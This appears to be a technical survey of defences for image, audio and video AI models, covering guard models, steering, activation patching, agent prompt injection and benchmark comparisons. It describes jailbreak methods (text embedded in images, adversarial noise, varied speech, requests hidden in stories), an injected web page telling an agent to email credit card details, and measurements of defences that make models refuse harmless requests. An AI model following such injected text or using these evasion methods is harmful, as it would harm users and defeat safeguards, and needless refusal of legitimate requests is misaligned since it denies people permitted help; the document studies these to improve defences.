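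The first row is an embedded-text attack. WildGuard blocked all 100 plain requests when they arrived as text, but none when the same words arrived in an image. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99 in both cases. This difference hardly changed the total number of refusals when the assistant was InternVL3. With GuardReasoner-VL, the guard blocked 99 requests and InternVL3 refused the other one. With a text-only guard, InternVL3 refused 91 and the guard blocked none. The difference was obvious with Pixtral, an assistant that complied more readily. Its ASR for requests in images was 60% without a guard, about the same with either of two text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

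A guard's share of the refusals can overstate the harm it prevents, because the assistant might have refused the blocked requests anyway. Qwen3-VL alone had an ASR of only 6% on the requests in images, so GuardReasoner-VL's 99 blocks prevented at most a handful of harmful replies. A guard's benefit has to be measured against a run without it. Compared with such a run, WildGuard lowered the ASR for disguised requests by 9 to 20 points, which is useful but far less than the 38 to 59 points it appeared to achieve when it received the plain requests.

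Zhang, Guan and colleagues always placed the whole harmful request in one channel, so the shares they report may not hold when the intent is split between image and text. Their method would also work on split requests, and would show whether a guard such as CrossGuard adds much to an assistant that already recognises some of them.

### The cost of false alarms

A guard that blocks more attacks usually blocks more harmless requests as well. On text requests, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful ones, 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones and 78 of 100 harmless ones chosen to look dangerous. Llama Guard 3, a text-only guard from Meta, blocked 81 of the harmful requests, 1 of the ordinary harmless ones and 10 of those chosen to look dangerous. If we again assume that 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks and the rest are ordinary harmless requests, WildGuard would refuse about 130 harmless requests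 for each attack it blocked, and Llama Guard 3 about 12. Samples of 100 give only rough rates, but WildGuard could easily be the worse choice for a service whose assistant already refuses most attacks.

Extending a guard to images adds to this problem, because the guard will sometimes misclassify harmless photographs that a text-only guard would never receive. Errors are especially likely on borderline pairs of image and text. Palaskar and colleagues found that models tended to treat a pair as harmful whenever one part was unsafe, even if the pair as a whole was educational. A guard with the same tendency would stop a history student from asking about a photograph of a war crime.

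A graded score such as SafeAtlas Guard's gives an operator more choice than a yes-or-no label. A service could block only items with high scores and send those with middling scores to an assistant with a stricter instruction. But small differences in score mean little. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues asked people which of two items was riskier, their answers matched the guard's order 96.6% of the time when the scores were at least 50 points apart, and 34.4% of the time when they were less than 5 points apart (many of the other answers were ties).

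Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* studies attacks that make guards such as LlavaGuard classify safe inputs as unsafe. Someone who can't get a harmful answer from a service could use such an attack to make it refuse other people's ordinary requests.

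## From 2025: sound, video and systems that take actions

Many assistants that accept photographs now accept speech and video too, and some can browse websites, send messages or make purchases. Most of the defences described so far are designed for a still image with a typed question. In their survey, Li and colleagues expect the main concepts to carry over to sound and video. The tests below suggest that the categories do carry over, but that a method designed for images can fail badly on sound.

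### What a transcript leaves out

An audio-language model is laid out much like LLaVA, with an audio encoder in place of the image encoder. The simplest defence is to transcribe the speech and run an ordinary text filter on the transcript. This can catch a harmful request that someone reads aloud, which is the spoken counterpart of an embedded-text attack.

A transcript keeps only the words. "I know where you live" could come from a neighbour offering a lift or from someone making a threat, and the voice may be the only way to tell which. *GuardReasoner-Omni* lists hostile tone, urgency and background sound among the things that transcription loses.

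A transcript filter can catch a perturbation attack if the harmful content appears in the transcript. When the attacker adds faint noise to a spoken harmful request, the transcript usually still contains the request. But *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks that embed a harmful payload in a harmless recording, and the transcript may then contain only harmless words.

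Audio also allows a kind of attack with no close counterpart in images. An attacker can keep the request the same but vary the speaker's accent, emotion, age, speed or language. This requires no access to the model's weights.

### A shared test of audio defences

Feng and colleagues converted 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests into speech and gave them to ten open models. They compared a safety instruction in the system prompt with VoiceShield, a guard built on the speech-recognition model Whisper. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) in per cent, with refusals of harmless requests in the last row.

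| Attack | No defence | VoiceShield | Safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Jailbreak prompt read aloud | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Request set inside a story | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Request among harmless material | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Varied manner of speaking, 20 tries | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |
| Altered recording, 20 tries | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| *Harmless requests refused* | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

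The two attacks with 20 tries counted as successful if any one try worked, so part of the 45.8% comes from repetition. But with the same number of tries, changing the manner of speaking worked twice as often as changing the recording's pitch, tempo or noise, so the manner of speaking seems to matter in itself. Preparing and trying the 20 versions took about 75 seconds per request, which is slow for a person but practical for software.

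VoiceShield stopped almost all jailbreak prompts read aloud but did little against varied speech. Against requests hidden among harmless material, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by only 8%, while refusing about 16% of the harmless requests that the models would otherwise have answered. Refusing requests at random at the same rate would have reduced the ASR by 16%.

The safety instruction helped against every attack, but it also led the models to refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Feng and colleagues report average attack success rates of 24.5% without a defence, 16.5% with VoiceShield and 6.4% with the instruction, including requests with no attack added. Over the five attacks alone, the averages are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

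### Borrowing defences from images

*JALMBench* (2025) adapted AdaShield and other safety instructions for audio models by replacing words such as "image" with "audio". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, tested how well borrowed defences work. They paired each harmful spoken question with a harmless one in similar words, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They then calculated

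balanced refusal rate = ½ [R_harm + (1 − R_safe)]

where R_harm and R_safe are the shares of harmful and harmless questions that the model refuses. Refusing at random gives 50%, and so does refusing everything.

They also tried steering the hidden states with two vectors. One pointed from the average state for harmful speech to the average for harmless speech. The other pointed from the states for harmful requests the model had answered to the states for those it had refused. The table shows the results, in per cent, on harmful FigStep questions converted to speech.

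| Defence | Qwen2-Audio: ASR | Balanced rate | Kimi-Audio: ASR | Balanced rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 70.2 | 15.6 | 61.4 |
| AdaShield | 30.0 | 69.8 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| Steering, harmful to harmless | 84.0 | 60.8 | 72.4 | 68.8 |
| Steering, answered to refused | 90.8 | 54.2 | 30.7 | 79.7 |
| SARSteer | 10.8 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 88.8 |

AdaShield stopped every attack on Kimi-Audio, but the model then hardly distinguished harmful questions from harmless ones (balanced rate 52.6%). Both kinds of steering made both models less safe.

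Lin and colleagues blame a difference between speech and text representations. In Qwen2-Audio, the hidden states for harmful and harmless text start out mixed and move apart in later layers, while those for speech are apart from the start. They argue that this early separation leaves no usable path from one group of speech states to the other.

A simpler explanation for the harmful-to-harmless vector is that it makes the later layers treat a dangerous request as harmless, so the model is less likely to refuse. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues saw a similar effect with images, where a vector of this kind moved the model's verdict towards "safe". This doesn't explain why the vector based on refusals failed, so speech may still be part of the problem.

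SARSteer, their own method, takes its direction from text. It runs each of 100 harmful recordings with and without the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that", and averages the change in the hidden state to get a vector v. It then removes the part of v that lies along the ten directions in which harmless requests vary most:

v⊥ = (I − UUᵀ) v,  h′ = h + α v⊥

The columns of U are the ten directions, I is the identity matrix, and α is 0.1. ASTRA removes harmful directions from the hidden state. SARSteer instead removes directions typical of harmless requests from the steering vector, so the steering pushes less along the directions that matter for ordinary requests. SARSteer had the best balanced rate on both models and hardly changed their scores on general audio questions. It cut Qwen2-Audio's ASR from 48.8% to 18.0% on AJailBench, a set of audio jailbreaks.

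*Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025) defends audio models at the training level, by fine-tuning them to refuse harmful questions asked plainly. It warns that jailbreaks and adversarial attacks may still succeed.

### Removing perturbations from sound

*SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) studied how small perturbations in speech affect two models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. Neither model complied with any of the harmful questions when the recording was clean or contained random noise. With optimised noise, the attack success rate rose to 79.5% and 91.7% respectively.

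Their defence looks for the neurons that the attack disturbs most. For neuron i, it calculates

Δᵢ = (1/L) Σₙ |Aᵢ(xₙ + δₙ) − Aᵢ(xₙ)|

where Aᵢ is the neuron's value, x the clean input, δ the perturbation, and L the length of the sequence. It then replaces the values of the most sensitive neurons with values from a clean version of the recording, a method called activation patching. Patching defeated up to 99% of the attacks on Qwen2-Audio. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language model left its score for ordinary conversation at 6.80 out of 10, compared with 6.77 with no defence.

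The safety and conversation scores come from different set-ups. The safety test patched in values from the original clean recording, which a real defender wouldn't have, while the conversation test used a denoised copy. Denoising alone stopped 99.2% of the attacks, so it was about as safe as patching, but its conversation score was lower, at 6.28.

Djanibekov and colleagues optimised the attacks against the undefended model. They argue that a defence that works against an attacker with the model's weights also works against weaker attackers, but their attacker didn't know about the defence. An adaptive attacker could optimise noise that the denoiser doesn't remove. Patching also triples the computation needed to run the model.

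ALMGuard works on the input's frequency bands. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) says that ALMGuard masks or monitors bands that affect safety judgements but matter less for understanding speech. Feng and colleagues instead say it adds a perturbation to selected bands to activate the model's own safety features. If they are right, ALMGuard is the audio counterpart of UniGuard, which adds a protective noise pattern to every image.

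*AEGIS* (September 2026) is another defence that works on hidden states. It finds that an audio model's hidden states can reflect the risk in a successful jailbreak even though the model doesn't refuse, much as Liang and colleagues found with images. AEGIS calculates a risk score in the middle layers, and a high score switches on small sets of extra weights in later layers that strengthen refusal. Harmless requests mostly don't trigger them. *AEGIS* reports tests on six audio models and says the defence also works on kinds of jailbreak left out of its training.

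### Harm spread over the frames of a video

An image guard can screen a video by scoring each frame separately and keeping the highest score:

s(video) = maxᵢ s(frameᵢ)

The result is the same whatever order the frames are in. Suppose a clip shows an adult taking a bottle of pills from a toddler. Played backwards, the same frames show the adult handing the pills over. *GuardReasoner-Omni* gives the example of a tutorial on assembling a dangerous device, in which no single frame has to look harmful.

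The GuardReasoner-Omni guard classifies the clip as a whole, along with any text, and writes out its reasoning before giving a label. Its training set contains 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio. The table compares its F1 on harmful videos with that of two guards built for text and images.

| Test | Llama Guard 4 | GuardReasoner-VL 7B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 8.2 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
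| XD-Violence | 19.0 | 86.3 | 95.9 |
| SafeSora | 38.6 | 43.2 | 57.9 |
| FVC | 28.4 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| VA-SafetyBench | 77.0 | 79.5 | 91.4 |

The first three collections also supplied training data for GuardReasoner-Omni, so the last two rows are better evidence. It leads in those as well. But a guard can have a high F1 and still make many errors. On FVC, GuardReasoner-Omni's accuracy was only 57.4%, compared with 79.8% for SafeWatch, a guard built specifically for video.

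The guard may have achieved these scores without using the order of events, because a fight or an explosion is often recognisable from one frame. GuardReasoner-VL did well on XD-Violence without any training on video.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence of this in *OmniGuard*, where they trained versions of their guard with one kind of input left out. The version trained without video had an F1 of 76.6 on video, compared with 78.9 when video was included. Most of the harm in their video tests must therefore be recognisable from what a guard can learn from text, still images and sound. A test of order would need pairs like the two versions of the pill-bottle clip.

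### One guard for every kind of input

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni both accept text, images, video and audio, which suits a defender who can't predict which of these an attacker will use. OmniGuard's 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 90.9 on the video benchmark SafeWatch-Bench, compared with 84.2 for GPT-4o.

OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni have uneven audio results. OmniGuard scored 87.8 on written requests read aloud by a speech synthesiser, but 43.7 on MuTox, a collection of toxic and non-toxic speech. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 100 on a spoken version of AdvBench and 45.4 on MuTox. Since AdvBench contains only harmful requests, a guard that flagged everything would also score 100. GuardReasoner-Omni's audio average of 86.0 is therefore better evidence that it recognises harmful sentences in a synthetic voice than that it can judge how people speak.

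Both guards write out their reasoning, which delays the decision. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning justifies the delay by training another version on labels alone. Its F1 on video was only slightly lower, at 79.8 compared with 81.4. But on text combined with video or audio, this version was less accurate than the model it started from.

### When the model can act

An agent is a model that can use software tools as well as write replies. *SoK* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 229 papers and reports, gives the example of an agent that visits a hotel's website. The page contains hidden instructions to email the user's credit card details to an attacker. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model follows text on a web page as if it came from the user.

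A guard trained to find violence or hate speech may let the injected text through, because people often ask assistants to email information. If the agent works from screenshots, software can extract the words for a text filter, but the filter still has to determine whether the user would want the agent to follow them.

System-level defences limit the damage when the model follows the wrong instruction. For a hotel booking, the surrounding software could allow the agent to open only certain websites, give it no access to email, and ask the user before it pays. If A is the set of actions that the software permits without confirmation, the worst the agent can do unsupervised is

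max over a in A of harm(a)

whatever the model has read. Making A smaller can lower this maximum without anyone having to recognise the attack, and it makes no difference whether the instruction arrived as text, an image or sound.

Limiting an agent's permissions also restricts legitimate work. An agent without email access can't send a booking to a colleague. Even with these limits, a hijacked agent could still choose the wrong hotel from the permitted sites. Confirmation works only if the user reads the request, and people who have to approve every step may stop reading. Permissions also don't prevent a harmful answer in an ordinary chat.

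When agents exchange messages, one compromised agent can affect the rest. Sun and colleagues describe a simulation of up to a million LLaVA agents, in which an adversarial image in one agent's memory spread harmful behaviour through the system. They recommend dividing a system into parts that have few privileges and restricting communication between those parts.

The proposed last resort is a circuit breaker that permanently shuts the system down if the share of harmful replies among the last K high-risk requests reaches a threshold. With K = 50 and a threshold of 5%, three harmful replies would be enough. This caps the damage, but it also lets anyone who can obtain three harmful replies shut the service down for everyone.

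Sun and colleagues also cite commercial practice to support system-level safeguards. They note that OpenAI emphasises restrictions on training data, safety evaluations and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. These measures help a developer find problems, but they don't limit what a running agent can do. GitHub Copilot's advice that developers review the code it generates is closer to confirmation. None of these measures is specific to images, sound or video.

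### The Defense Coverage Index

Sun and colleagues argue that system-level limits are better in principle, using a formula from communications engineering for how much information a noisy channel can carry:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

The survey interprets C as the attacker's capacity to cause harm, B as the actions and data flows that the system allows, and S/N as the strength of the attack after defences such as denoising. If B is 1 and S/N is 1,023, C is 10. Halving S/N lowers C only to about 9, while halving B lowers it to 5. The arithmetic is correct, but the larger effect of halving B depends entirely on the choice of formula. The survey justifies the formula by analogy with research on how much data robust models need, but does not measure whether harm follows it.

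Their practical comparison covers 15 defences and uses the Defense Coverage Index (DCI), the share of attacks that a defence handles well enough:

DCI(d, A) = (1/|A|) Σ e(d, a)

Here A is a set of attacks, and e(d, a) is 1 if defence d meets a chosen threshold against attack a and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the calculation for perturbed images sent to MiniGPT-4 with 40 harmful instructions, with an attack success rate (ASR) below 5% as the threshold.

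| Perturbation budget | No defence | JPEG compression | Safety filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 64/255 | 47.5% | 35.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| No limit | 85.0% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| *DCI* | | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The filter is clearly better than compression here, but the index is a crude measure of how much better. Compression cut the ASR from 80% to 25%, which did not raise its index at all. The filter scores only 0.50 because two of its results are exactly 5%, or two harmful replies out of 40. One fewer harmful reply in each of those rows would have raised its index to 1.00. A system that refused every request would also score 1.00, because the threshold does not take harmless requests into account.

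The thresholds vary between tests, so DCIs from different tests can't be compared. For embedded text the ASR had to be below 20%, and for prompt injection the F1 had to be above 0.85. Each DCI is based on only three to five equally weighted attacks, none of which used sound or video.

Sun and colleagues conclude that system-level limits protect more consistently than model-level methods. But their safety filter uses GPT-3.5 to check the finished reply, which this report classifies as an output-level defence. None of the 15 defences restricts an agent's data sources or permissions, or prompts a user to confirm an action. The results support checking replies as well as cleaning images, though checking replies isn't always more effective. Compression and the filter both scored 1.00 against images that trigger a hidden behaviour in LLaVA.

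The prompt-injection tests used detectors that examine the input. GPT-3.5 had to decide whether text messages were spam, while injected instructions told it to do a different task. DataSentinel, a detector fine-tuned for this, caught every injection with a 1% false-alarm rate and scored 1.00. A general language model used as a filter wrongly flagged 69% of harmless messages and scored zero.

Another method, known-answer detection, gives a model the suspect text along with a task that has a known answer. If the model doesn't return that answer, the text has probably diverted it. The method raised no false alarms but caught only 4% to 77% of injections, depending on the attack. The survey lists its DCI as 0.80, but by the stated thresholds it should be 0.20, because the method reaches the required F1 on only one of the five attacks. All five attacks were typed text, so the scores don't show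 how well any of these detectors would find an instruction in a screenshot.

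## How surveys and toolkits classify the same methods, 2024 to 2026

Disagreements like the one over Sun and colleagues' safety filter are common. Eight surveys and toolkits from November 2024 to October 2026 each classify defences differently, and they often put the same method in different categories.

How a method is classified affects any comparison between categories. JailGuard is far slower than AdaShield, for example, so counting JailGuard as an input-level defence makes that category look much slower on average.

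### The published schemes

In November 2024, Liu, Cui and colleagues divided defences into four levels, in the order a request passes through them: input, encoder, generator and output. At each level they separate discriminative defences, which only label a request or reply as safe or unsafe, from transformative ones, which change what the model generates. Of the 18 defences they list for models that take images and text and reply in text, 4 are discriminative and 14 are transformative. The distinction is useful because a defence that only labels leaves the model's abilities intact, so its main drawback is false alarms.

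The levels are less clear. The encoder level contains both Sim-CLIP, which retrains the encoder inside the protected model, and CIDER, which compares image and text using separate encoders. A company that rents its model from a provider could use CIDER but not Sim-CLIP. The generator level covers the whole model, so it contains both VLGuard, which retrains the weights, and ASTRA, which changes hidden states while the model runs.

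*A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, which Ye, Rong and colleagues published in February 2025, first divides defences by phase of the model's life cycle. Training-phase defences act while developers build the model, and inference-phase defences act while it answers requests. The survey then divides inference-phase defences into input sanitisation, internal optimisation, output validation and multi-stage integration. The last group contains only ETA, which checks both the image and the reply.

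A company that rents its model can use the split by phase to rule out some defences at once. The boundary between internal and output defences is harder to draw. CoCA and Immune both adjust the scores from which the model picks its next word. Liu, Cui and colleagues put them at the output level, but Ye and colleagues count them as internal.

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit released in December, lets users combine attacks and defences. It therefore separates off-model defences, which attach to a model from outside, from on-model defences, which work inside it. Off-model defences process either the input or the output. On-model defences either intervene while the model generates its reply or change its weights.

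The groups are very uneven. Of the 16 defences that Jia and colleagues describe, ten process the input and only VLGuard changes the weights. Their introduction describes on-model defences as training or fine-tuning, but the group includes CoCA and HiddenDetect, which don't train the model.

*Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, January 2026) sorts defences into three layers. Perception-layer defences examine the input, for instance by testing whether altered copies of a request get consistent replies. Generation-layer defences steer the model's choice of words or review its reply. Parameter-layer defences change the model's weights through preference training.

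Chen and colleagues use another set of labels for individual methods: prompt perturbation, response evaluation and model fine-tuning. The two sets roughly match, but the fine-tuning group includes AdaShield, which they describe as needing no fine-tuning, and JailBreakV-28K, which is a benchmark.

Two other schemes from 2026 cover language models more generally. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes prompt-level, model-level and system-level defences. Its system level includes guard models, runtime monitoring and controls on an agent's tools and memory. None of the other seven schemes has a category for such controls, probably because they were designed with chat in mind, where the worst outcome is a harmful reply. But guard models fit the system level poorly, because a guard labels a request or a reply and doesn't limit what an agent can do if the label is wrong.

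*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) classifies defences by five deployment stages: pre-filter, system prompt, fine-tuning, intra-process and post-filter. This separates safety instructions from filters that block requests. Jia and colleagues put both under input processing, although a filter stops blocked requests from reaching the model, while a safety instruction works only if the model follows it.

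In August 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues divided defences into safety fine-tuning, preference-based optimisation and training-free methods, and split the last group into input, internal and output levels. They criticised earlier surveys for carrying over categories from models with one kind of input, but their own scheme is close to Ye and colleagues' life cycle, with the training phase divided by training method. The main difference is that they add three requirements for multi-modal defences.

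### One method, several categories

The table shows where five of these groups put four well-known methods. A dash means that the survey doesn't classify the method.

| Source | CIDER | JailGuard | ECSO | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Cui and colleagues | Encoder | Output | Output | Input |
| Ye and colleagues | Input | Output | Output | Input |
| Jia and colleagues | Input | Input | Input | Input |
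| Chen and colleagues | – | Prompt perturbation | Response evaluation | – |
| Li, Zhao and colleagues | Internal | – | Output | Fine-tuning |

CIDER is a detector that compares the vectors of the image and the text before and after denoising. Liu, Cui and colleagues and Li, Zhao and colleagues seem to classify it by those vectors, since vectors normally come from inside a model. But CIDER doesn't take them from the model it protects. Xu and colleagues used LLaVA's encoders for every model they protected, including GPT-4V, which they could reach only through its interface. Ye and colleagues and Jia and colleagues classify CIDER by its position in front of the model, which better reflects who can use it.

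**JailGuard.** This method looks for disagreement among the model's replies to altered copies of a request. Liu, Cui and colleagues classify it by the replies it reads. Jia and colleagues go by its purpose, which is to decide whether to accept the input. (Ye and colleagues list JailGuard as output validation but describe it as comparing the altered inputs with the original, which would make it an input method.)

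Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who designed JailGuard, divide an application into three stages: processing the input, querying the model, and carrying out a task with the reply, such as displaying it or sending an email. They place JailGuard before the querying stage. JailGuard does act before the model receives the user's original request, but by then it has already queried the model with altered copies of it.

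**ECSO.** Jia and colleagues write the two kinds of off-model defence as

input processing: y = M(D_in(T, I))

output processing: y = D_out(M(T, I))

where M is the protected model, T the text, I the image and y the final reply. D_in and D_out are the defences. ECSO doesn't fit the first formula, because it begins by running the model on the original request:

y₀ = M(T, I)

If the model judges its first reply, y₀, harmful, ECSO replaces it with y = M(T, c), where c is a written description of the image. Jia and colleagues appear to have classified ECSO by this second run, which does change the input. But ECSO needs the first reply to decide whether a second run is necessary, so the other four groups' classification is more convincing.

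Li, Zhao and colleagues list UniGuard as fine-tuning across modalities. Its designers used LLaVA's gradients to optimise a pattern of image noise and a text suffix that they add to the input, but they did not change the model's weights.

Li and colleagues use the label "training-free" inconsistently. They apply it to BlueSuffix, which trains a small language model to write suffixes, and to MLLM-Protector, which trains a detector and a rewriter. But they put GuardReasoner-VL, which also trains a separate model, under preference-based optimisation. A consistent classification would count training only when it changes the model that answers the user.

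### A rule with three questions

The disagreements come from sorting by different properties. Three questions keep the properties apart:

1. What does the defence read?
2. What does it change?
3. How far must the user's request get through the protected model before the defence can act?

If a defence changes something, its category depends on what it changes. It is training-level if it changes the protected model's weights, input-level if it changes the request, representation-level if it changes hidden states, output-level if it changes the reply or the choice of words, and system-level if it changes what the surrounding software may receive or do.

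Many detectors only allow or refuse and change nothing, so the third answer determines their level. A detector is input-level if it can decide before the protected model processes the user's request, representation-level if it needs signals the model computes while processing the request, and output-level if it needs the reply.

The first answer shows what access the defender needs and what the defence might miss, but it doesn't affect the category. The rule classifies the four methods as follows.

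| Method | What it reads | What it changes | When it can act | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Vectors of the image and text, from separate encoders | Nothing; it allows or refuses | Before the model processes the request | Input |
| JailGuard | The model's replies to altered copies | Nothing; it allows or refuses | Before the model processes the original request | Input |
| ECSO | The request and the model's first reply | The reply | After the first reply | Output |
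| UniGuard | Nothing; it treats every request alike | The image and the text | Before the model processes the request | Input |

JailGuard fits least well, since it needs the model's replies. However, it never checks the reply the user will receive, so someone who installed it as an output defence would expect protection it doesn't provide.

The third question is when a defence can act, rather than when it runs, because an operator can change the schedule. To save time, a service could start answering the original request while JailGuard was still testing the copies, and hold back the reply until the test finished. JailGuard would still be the same input-level method, with the same weaknesses.

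The rule also settles some harder cases. FlowGuard is representation-level, like NEARSIDE, because it needs the model's first-word probabilities for the full request, even though it doesn't read hidden states. A guard model is input-level when it checks what goes into the assistant and output-level when it checks the reply. CoCA and Immune are output-level because they change the choice of words. ETA is also output-level because it changes only the reply, although it reads the image too.

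SafeSteer changes both the hidden states and the choice of words, so it needs two labels. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each method every label that applies, arguing that a single label for the main mechanism would hide combinations. It reviews 272 studies, mostly about text, and sorts defences by goal (detecting an attack or limiting its effect), then by the point where the defence observes or intervenes, and then by what the defence does there.

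Multiple labels describe methods like SafeSteer more accurately, but they make categories harder to compare because one result then counts in several of them. A survey that uses them still needs a rule for assigning each label. Hong and colleagues cite JailGuard's comparison of replies as an example of output-level detection, which again confuses what a method reads with what it protects.

Their software also shows that a name isn't enough to classify a defence. They tested a perplexity filter, which flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability. In the paper they cite for it, the filter uses a separate model to check the user's prompt. The version in their software has the protected model generate several candidate replies, scores them, and returns the most probable one if it passes a threshold. The original is an input-level defence and the new version is an output-level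 one, so test results for one are weak evidence of how well the other works.

### Three requirements for multi-modal defences

Li and colleagues argue that a defence for multi-modal models has to meet three requirements that text-only defences don't face:

- **Modality-agnostic readiness.** The defence shouldn't assume which modality the attacker has used, or what kind of attack to expect.
- **Cross-modal safety.** It should protect the modalities together, because separate protections can disturb the way the model combines them.
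- **Internal safety intervention.** It should act at the stages where the model aligns and fuses its inputs, as well as at the input and the output.

They assessed 32 methods against these three requirements, including some that target false answers rather than attacks. Six meet all three, among them HiddenDetect, SafePTR, Immune and adversary-aware DPO. CIDER meets the second and third but not the first, presumably because it looks only for perturbed images. ECSO meets only the second, and UniGuard only the first. JailGuard is not among the 32.

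The marks for cross-modal safety are hard to accept, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they assigned them. Of the 32 methods, 29 have one, including a filter that screens requests without using the image and MLLM-Protector, whose detector receives neither the image nor the question. UniGuard has none, although it protects both the image and the text, and Li and colleagues themselves describe it as enforcing defences that take account of interactions between modalities.

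The first requirement has the strongest support, since text filters and perturbation detectors each miss whole classes of attack. But a method would have to defend against every kind of attack to meet it literally, so the requirement is better as a long-term aim than as a pass-or-fail test.

Li and colleagues suggest that future models could detect an unreliable modality and give it less weight or reject it. This might help against a perturbed image when the text still shows what the user wants. It would not help with the rooftop photograph and the remark about falling, because neither is corrupted and ignoring either one would hide the danger.

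The second requirement is correct for such cases, but the wider claim that separate protections work against each other has less support. Oh and colleagues optimised UniGuard's image noise and text suffix one after the other, and the combination still worked better than either alone. This suggests that separate protections can work better together when the image and the text each contain an attack.

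The third requirement is the weakest, because a defence doesn't have to act where the attack takes effect. Li and colleagues argue that an attack can take effect while the model aligns or fuses its inputs, where anything that monitors only the input and output can't observe it. But a harmful request still has to produce a harmful reply or action, and a guard that receives the image, the text and the reply could stop it there. Such a guard could meet the first two requirements without access to the model's internal signals.

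Liang and colleagues' work on hidden states shows that internal signals can be useful, but requiring internal access would exclude almost every defence available to a company that rents its model.

### Sorting by stage or by attack

All eight schemes sort defences mainly by where or how they act. Sorting them by the attacks they stop would answer the question many readers start with, for example what to do about instructions hidden in images. It would also expose gaps that a list of pipeline stages can hide. A company could install an image cleaner, a reward model and a reply filter, one for each of three stages, and still have nothing that recognises a split-intent request.

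Sorting defences by attack requires clear classes of attack, which are no easier to define than classes of defence. Li and colleagues propose three classes of attack. In compromised modality integration, one input carries the attack into the rest of the model. In modality misalignment, the attacker moves an image's vector away from its true meaning or towards a chosen one. Fused safety risks arise when individually harmless inputs become harmful in combination.

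Li and colleagues discuss FigStep's embedded-text attacks under both compromised integration and fused risks, and another attack, which gives an image a vector close to that of harmful content, under both compromised integration and misalignment. They do not connect their classes of attack to their classes of defence. Their list of 32 methods shows which requirements each method meets, but not which of the three threats it addresses.

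Liu, Cui and colleagues sort attacks and defences into the same four levels, but an attack at one level does not always need a defence at the same level. A hardened encoder, a denoiser, a monitor of hidden states and a reply filter can each stop some perturbation attacks. Sorting defences by attack would group these four together, although hardening the encoder requires retraining the model, the monitor requires reading its hidden states, and the denoiser and reply filter work with a model used through an API.

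The attacks that a defence stops can also vary with the model it protects, even when its design stays the same. JailGuard detected far more perturbation attacks with GPT-4V's replies than with LLaVA's. If defences were classified by the attacks they stop, it would belong firmly in the perturbation class for GPT-4V and hardly at all for LLaVA, although its place in the pipeline is the same for both.

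The stage at which a defence intervenes is therefore the better basis for the categories, because it follows from the design and largely determines who can install the defence. Which attacks a defence covers is a test result, so it should be reported beside the category, along with the model and attacks used in the test. Hong and colleagues link classes of attack to the weaknesses they exploit. They say that these links can suggest where a defence may fail against other kinds of attack, but that the labels alone don't establish the cause.

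## Side-by-side tests of the categories, 2024 to 2026

A defence's results depend heavily on how a team runs the test. For FigStep's embedded-text attack on the same undefended model, LLaVA-1.5, Zong et al. measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.4%, Ghosal et al. 58.6%, Zeng et al. 42.8% and Jia et al. 15.5%. When Zeng et al. added their defence, SafeSteer, the rate fell to 23.4%, which is still higher than the rate Jia et al. measured with no defence.

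The teams used different harmful requests and definitions of a successful attack. Zong and colleagues counted every reply without a refusal phrase, Ghosal and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of three replies was harmful, and Jia and colleagues counted only detailed replies. Measurements of delay also vary. The JailGuard paper reports 53 seconds per request on LLaVA, while *VLMShield* (2026) reports a latency of 291 seconds for the same method. A fair comparison of the categories therefore requires one team to test them all under the same conditions.

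### MMJ-Bench

*MMJ-Bench*, an early side-by-side test from August 2024, ran 200 harmful requests through six attacks on six open models, then added four defences. It scored each undefended reply twice, once with GPT-4 and once with a classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. FigStep's average ASR was 51.7% with GPT-4 but 25.1% with the classifier. For ImgJP, a perturbation attack, the two rates were close, at 46.1% and 42.1%.

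The researchers suspect that models often described the harmful text in a picture without complying with it. GPT-4 received only the reply, so it could easily misclassify a description as compliance.

The table gives the classifier's results for the defences. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest average ASR, in per cent, across the attacks of that kind.

| Defence | Category | Generated images or pictures of text | Perturbed images |
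|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.2–26.4 | 36.5–42.1 |
| VLGuard (four models) | Training | 2.9–8.5 | 0.8–3.6 |
| AdaShield-A | Input | 0.9–2.8 | not tested |
| CIDER | Input | not tested | 2.7–12.0 |
| JailGuard | Input | 11.7–16.3 | 19.6–26.5 |

VLGuard worked against the widest range of attacks, but it barely helped Qwen-VL, where it cut FigStep's attack success rate only from 42.0% to 33.0%. AdaShield-A and CIDER did about as well as VLGuard against the attacks they were built for.

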